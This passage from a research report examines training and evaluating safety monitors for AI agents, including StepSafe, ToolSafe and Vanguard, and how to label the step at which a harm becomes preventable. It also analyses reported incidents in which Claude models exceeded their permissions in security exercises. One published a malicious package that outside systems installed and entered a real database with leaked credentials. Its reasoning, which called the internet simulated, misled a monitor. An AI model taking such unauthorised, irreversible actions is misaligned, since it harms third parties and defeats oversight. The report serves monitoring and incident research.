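Gu and colleagues measure the result with Youden's J, which is the percentage of unsafe runs a monitor flags minus the percentage of safe runs it flags. A monitor that flags everything, or flags at random, scores 0. Across 4,033 runs from five safety benchmarks, StepSafe flagged 73.0% of the unsafe runs and 20.0% of the safe ones, for a J of 53.0. The best earlier open monitor, StepGuard, scored 46.2. Frontier models given only a prompt scored higher than both, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 64.0.

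The next table shows the results as each part of the training is added. The last column is based on 327 pairs of runs, each pair containing one safe and one unsafe run on the same task.

| Training | Harms not stopped in time (%) | Safe runs left alone (%) | J | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 64.1 | 28.5 | 36.4 |
| Imitating labelled examples | 35.4 | 81.8 | 46.2 | 70.9 |
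| Adding the staged reward | 27.2 | 79.1 | 51.9 | 68.2 |
| Adding feedback on the reasoning | 27.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 75.5 |

Most of the gain came from imitation, which was enough to match StepGuard. Adding the staged reward led the monitor to stop more harms, but also to flag more of the safe runs in the pairs. Feedback on the monitor's reasoning corrected this extra flagging.

The evidence for the finer details of the reward is weaker. Without the imitation stage, J was 41.2 with the staged reward, 39.6 with a reward for the whole replay, and 41.0 with a plain right-or-wrong reward at each point. When Gu and colleagues repeated the full training with three random seeds, J had a standard deviation of 0.8, so these gaps may be partly noise. The staged reward did make the monitor's first stop fall exactly on the boundary more often, in 30.7% of unsafe runs compared with 26.5% under the right-or-wrong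 reward.

J gives equal weight to a missed harm and a false alarm, which may not suit a company whose agent handles payments. Developers can adjust the balance between these errors by changing the reward. Raising the score for a correct decision to continue from 1 to 1.25 cut the share of safe runs flagged from 20.0% to 15.7%, but increased the share of harms not stopped in time from 27.6% to 32.4%.

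An enabling step can produce contradictory training data. In five of the ten typical supplier-report runs, the agent attaches the bank details. Two of these runs end in a leak, so asking at step 3 earns +1, while the other three end safely, so asking at the same point earns −1. If every run counts equally, continuing has the better average score. If the rare intervention steps get half the total weight, asking scores better. Either way, the monitor learns from how the runs happened to end, although the ambiguous name was visible in all five. A labeller can avoid this by labelling the shared history the same way in both kinds of run. Gu and colleagues do this in the 512 pairs they generated, giving the safe and unsafe versions identical labels until the boundary.

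### Labels for single actions and unfinished episodes

*ToolSafe* uses simpler labels. It labels each proposed tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also labels whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack. The reward starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each wrong label, so a response that misjudges the call's safety can still earn 2/3.

The resulting monitor, TS-Guard, classified 95.0% of calls correctly on one benchmark and 84.8% on another. The first figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the training data included other domains from the same benchmark. When the monitor gave the agent its reason for flagging a call and let the agent try again, harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average. Under prompt injection, the agents also completed about 10% more of their legitimate work. These labels suit a monitor that checks one action at a time,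 but they do not record how long the agent has left before the harm becomes irreversible.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) labels unfinished episodes. It cuts each simulated run at important decisions and marks the part before the cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. Each part is paired with a summary of what happened next. A monitor called Vanguard learns to predict that summary and then to use its prediction when judging the episode. Training rewards a prediction both for matching what happened and for leading to a correct judgement.

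Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or other unsafe outcomes occurred an average of 7.1% of the time with Vanguard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% with no defence. On LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, the rate was 7.5% with Vanguard and 21.1% with a version trained without the prediction task. Predicting the future seems to help when an early step only makes a later harm possible. But each summary describes only one continuation. After step 3 of the supplier report, 60% of continuations are safe, so a label based on the recorded ending will be wrong about many other continuations.

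GPT-5.5 produced all 75,180 of Xiong and colleagues' labels. GPT-5.6 proposed Gu and colleagues' labels, and a separate model checked them. A monitor trained on model-generated labels learns the labelling model's consistent mistakes. If that model often fails to flag unnecessary attachments, training on more of its labels will only make the monitor miss them more reliably.

Gu and colleagues ranked 14 monitors using their timing labels and got almost the same order as with the benchmarks' own safe-or-unsafe labels. This agreement is good evidence that they rarely placed the last preventable step too early, because alarms raised in time would then have counted as misses. It would not show whether they placed the step too late, since alarms raised after the harm would then count as successes. The comparison also does not test the signal or the boundary.

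### Raising the alarm in time

Felicia and colleagues test timing with the early intervention rate. If r is the first unsafe step and d is the step of the monitor's first alarm, the rate is

(unsafe runs with r ≤ d ≤ r + 3) / (unsafe runs with any alarm).

In testing, a detector that searches for 847 suspicious text patterns raised an alarm in 86% of unsafe runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 expected from picking a step at random. Its alarms came an average of five steps before the violation, and it also raised alarms in 77.8% of clean runs. It was reacting to text that appears in ordinary programming work.

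A language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, raised an alarm in 95% of unsafe runs and 5.6% of clean ones, with an early intervention rate of 0.89. If 8.1% of runs were unsafe, as in the researchers' larger test set, about 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% of the pattern detector's. Real accidents may be much rarer. If only one run in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 2% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

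The judge's advantage in timing is better established than its low rate of false alarms. On 1,278 runs built from the incidents used to develop the detectors, the judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the pattern detector flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute this reversal to the shared source material. The judge's alarms were still better timed, at 0.59 against 0.26.

The measure works poorly for harms that happen in one action. In the supplier report, the first unsafe step is step 5, when the agent sends the email. An alarm at step 6 falls within the three-step window and counts as early, even though the agent has already sent the bank details. For irreversible actions, a developer should count only alarms raised at or before the last preventable step. The rate also excludes runs with no alarm, so developers should report it alongside the share of unsafe runs detected.

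Blaming enabling steps causes the opposite problem. The following alarms would each stop both leaks in the ten typical runs of the supplier-report agent.

| What triggers the alarm | Runs stopped | Leaks prevented | Runs stopped that would not have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details enter the attachment | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The agent addresses the draft to the outsider | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| An email with bank details is about to go to the outsider | 2 | 2 | 0 |

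If the agent improved and picked the wrong address in only 1% of runs, the first alarm would stop 500 runs in every 1,000 to prevent five leaks. The second would stop ten and the third five, but if the monitor missed the third step, it would have no later chance to prevent the leak. An enabling step can justify a question, which takes the employee a few seconds, but it rarely justifies a block. It would be sensible to ask the employee about the ambiguous name early and reserve the block for the email.

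### Investigating a real incident

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Instead, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

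| When | What happened | Role in the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. | Enabling condition |
| Before the run | The prompt denied any internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. | Enabling condition |
| Action 30 | The model reached the real internet. | Enabling step |
| About action 67 | It committed to publishing the package. | Candidate for the decisive error |
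| Actions 81–82 | It noticed signs that the internet was real, then decided that it was simulated. | Discounted evidence |
| About actions 1395–1450 | It published the package, and outside systems installed it. | Harmful act |
| About actions 1456–1560 | It used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. | Further harm |

The configuration error passes the but-for test, since the model could not have published anything without a connection. But fixing the network would leave the model just as likely to explain away evidence the next time a safeguard failed. Which step counts as the first unsafe one also depends on the rule. If the rule banned using any outside service, the first unsafe step would come long before publication, when the model was trying to open accounts and find money.

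*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, described the events as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. That account relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, after testing this explanation of the same run, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its written reasoning.

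It showed each tool result to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier history, and they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with a clear statement that the system was real. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so in the middle of the task.

Anthropic also reran the model for five turns from action 67 with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

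These results make it hard to blame only action 82, where the model talked itself out of its doubts, because stronger doubts did not change what it did. The model also came to discount real-world effects gradually. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask about these effects, about 88% of answers acknowledged them shortly after the model committed to its plan, and almost none did by the time it published the package. An accurate label would cover a range of steps and use action 82 as the clearest example.

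Reruns can correct mistaken praise as well as mistaken blame. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking after it recognised a real company, and Anthropic cited this in its July account as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

The public record leaves several questions open. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5's internal states was inconclusive, so nobody can say whether the model believed its own explanation. The company found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. None of its reported reruns of this case removed the prompt's false statement about internet access, so the effect of that statement is unknown. A Claude model simulated the tool results in the longer reruns, and the company reported no measurement of how closely the reruns matched the original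 episode. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

A language model used to label an incident could repeat the July mistake. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation misled it. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A reviewer should therefore run the labeling model both with and without the agent's explanations, and look closely at any step where the labels differ.

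### Repairing the blamed step

A developer can test a label, whatever its use, by repairing the blamed step and running the agent again. The repair should reduce harm more than a placebo rerun does, and the agent should still do its job. If the auditor needs only payment totals and the employee answers questions correctly, ten typical runs of the supplier-report agent would go as follows.

| Repair | Runs that leak | Runs in which the auditor gets the report |
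|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Find the files by searching instead of listing the folder | 2 | 6 |
| Leave out the bank details | 0 | 6 |
| Confirm an ambiguous recipient | 0 | 10 |
| Block emails that contain bank details | 0 | 3 |
| Block all email | 0 | 0 |

The search leaves the leak rate unchanged, so the folder listing was not to blame. The last four repairs all prevent the leak, so only the second column of results separates the good ones from the bad. If a repair did nothing, there would still be about a 1% chance that none of 20 fresh runs leaked, so 20 runs are enough for a first check here. For rarer harms, the developer would have to restore the state from shortly before the blamed step and start the runs there.

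Anthropic ran the first half of this check on Claude Opus 4.7, which had mistaken a real company for its fictional target. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in about 67% when a record was added showing that the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model therefore seems to have gone wrong by assuming it had permission, rather than by failing to recognise a real company. Anthropic did not report how the notice or the instruction affected the model's work on its intended target.

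Testing whether safe work survives a monitor's interruptions requires a live agent. Gu and colleagues test StepSafe on recorded runs, in which the agent cannot answer a question and carry on. They count a safe run as undisturbed only if StepSafe raises no alarm, so their measure misses work that would have continued after an interruption. The tests in *ToolSafe* come closer because the agent receives the objection and can choose another action.

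Developers can also misjudge how much a training method reduces a model's usefulness. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company released the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. After the incident, further experiments led the company to conclude that the exercises had probably not caused much laziness and that leaving them out had been a mistake.
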